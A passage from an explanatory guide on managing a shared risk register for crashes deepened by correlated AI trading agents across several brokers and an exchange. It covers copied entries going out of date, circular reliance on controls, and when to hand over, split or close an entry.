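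Copies also go out of date. Suppose B's register copies a statement from the shared entry that agents could deepen a crash to 17.3%. A then speeds up its agents and tells the regulator, which revises the shared entry. B's risk committee keeps using the old figure because nobody has updated its copy. A linked entry should therefore repeat as little of the shared text as possible, and give the shared entry's number and version and the date someone last compared the two entries.

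The most dangerous failure occurs when each party relies on another to act. The brokers might rely on the exchange to pause trading in a crash, while the exchange relies on the brokers to halt their agents. In the simulation, a pause like the one on American exchanges was not enough by itself, since 400 DeepSeek agents still deepened the larger crash from 9.2% to 12.9%. When a fake headline caused the selling instead, the pause didn't start in any of 300 runs, partly because the exchange set its price limits from a five-minute average that fell with the price.

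Each linked entry should list the other parties' controls that it relies on. The coordinating owner can then look for circular reliance, such as a broker and an exchange that each rely on the other's controls. Each control also needs one named person and the date of its last successful test.

### Handing over, splitting and closing an entry

In the illustration, an analyst at the exchange opened entry 12 after noticing that orders from A and B often arrived together. The exchange couldn't make the brokers halt their agents, so it asked the regulator to take over. As on the railways, the exchange should remain the owner until the regulator has assessed the risk and accepted it in writing. It should also hand over the sequence and the assumptions, so that no later manager replaces the halt with a stop-loss. If the regulator refused or missed an agreed deadline, the exchange should mark the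 entry "no suitable owner" and send it to a more senior body rather than quietly return it to its own list of controlled risks.

The regulator should split an entry when its parts need different controls. Wang and Saxena's fake headline made agents at every broker sell at once. Requiring a second source for news removed the agents' effect in that case, but made no difference when they were reacting to falling prices. Separate entries would let one team work on news and another on price falls. Both entries should refer to the same halts, which work in either case, so that nobody weakens the halts to suit only one case.

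Splitting this entry by firm would be a mistake. Three entries of £1 million each would leave out the £6 million that arises only when the brokers' agents sell together, and each might look too small to bother with. The railway regulation lets experts set aside hazards whose risk is very small, but only if all such hazards together stay below a defined proportion of the overall risk. The same limit would be sensible whenever a register's keeper divides an entry into smaller ones.

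A quiet period is a poor reason to close an entry. Even if each block sale had a 45% chance of causing a crash, five more sales would all pass without one about one time in 20 (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). Five quiet sales would therefore let the regulator rule out a near-certain crash, but not a substantial chance of one.

The regulator also should not close the entry if A moves its agents to another model, because mixed models still deepened the larger crash in the simulation. It could close the entry if one of the necessary conditions were permanently removed, for example if all three brokers stopped letting agents sell without a customer's approval. If the halts worked in a joint test and everyone agreed that the remaining risk was tolerable, "accepted" would be a more accurate status than "closed", and the review events should stay in force. A broker that withdrew its agents could close its own linked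 entry before the shared entry was closed. If C did so, the shared entry would still have to stay open, because A's and B's agents could cause a £6 million loss without C's.
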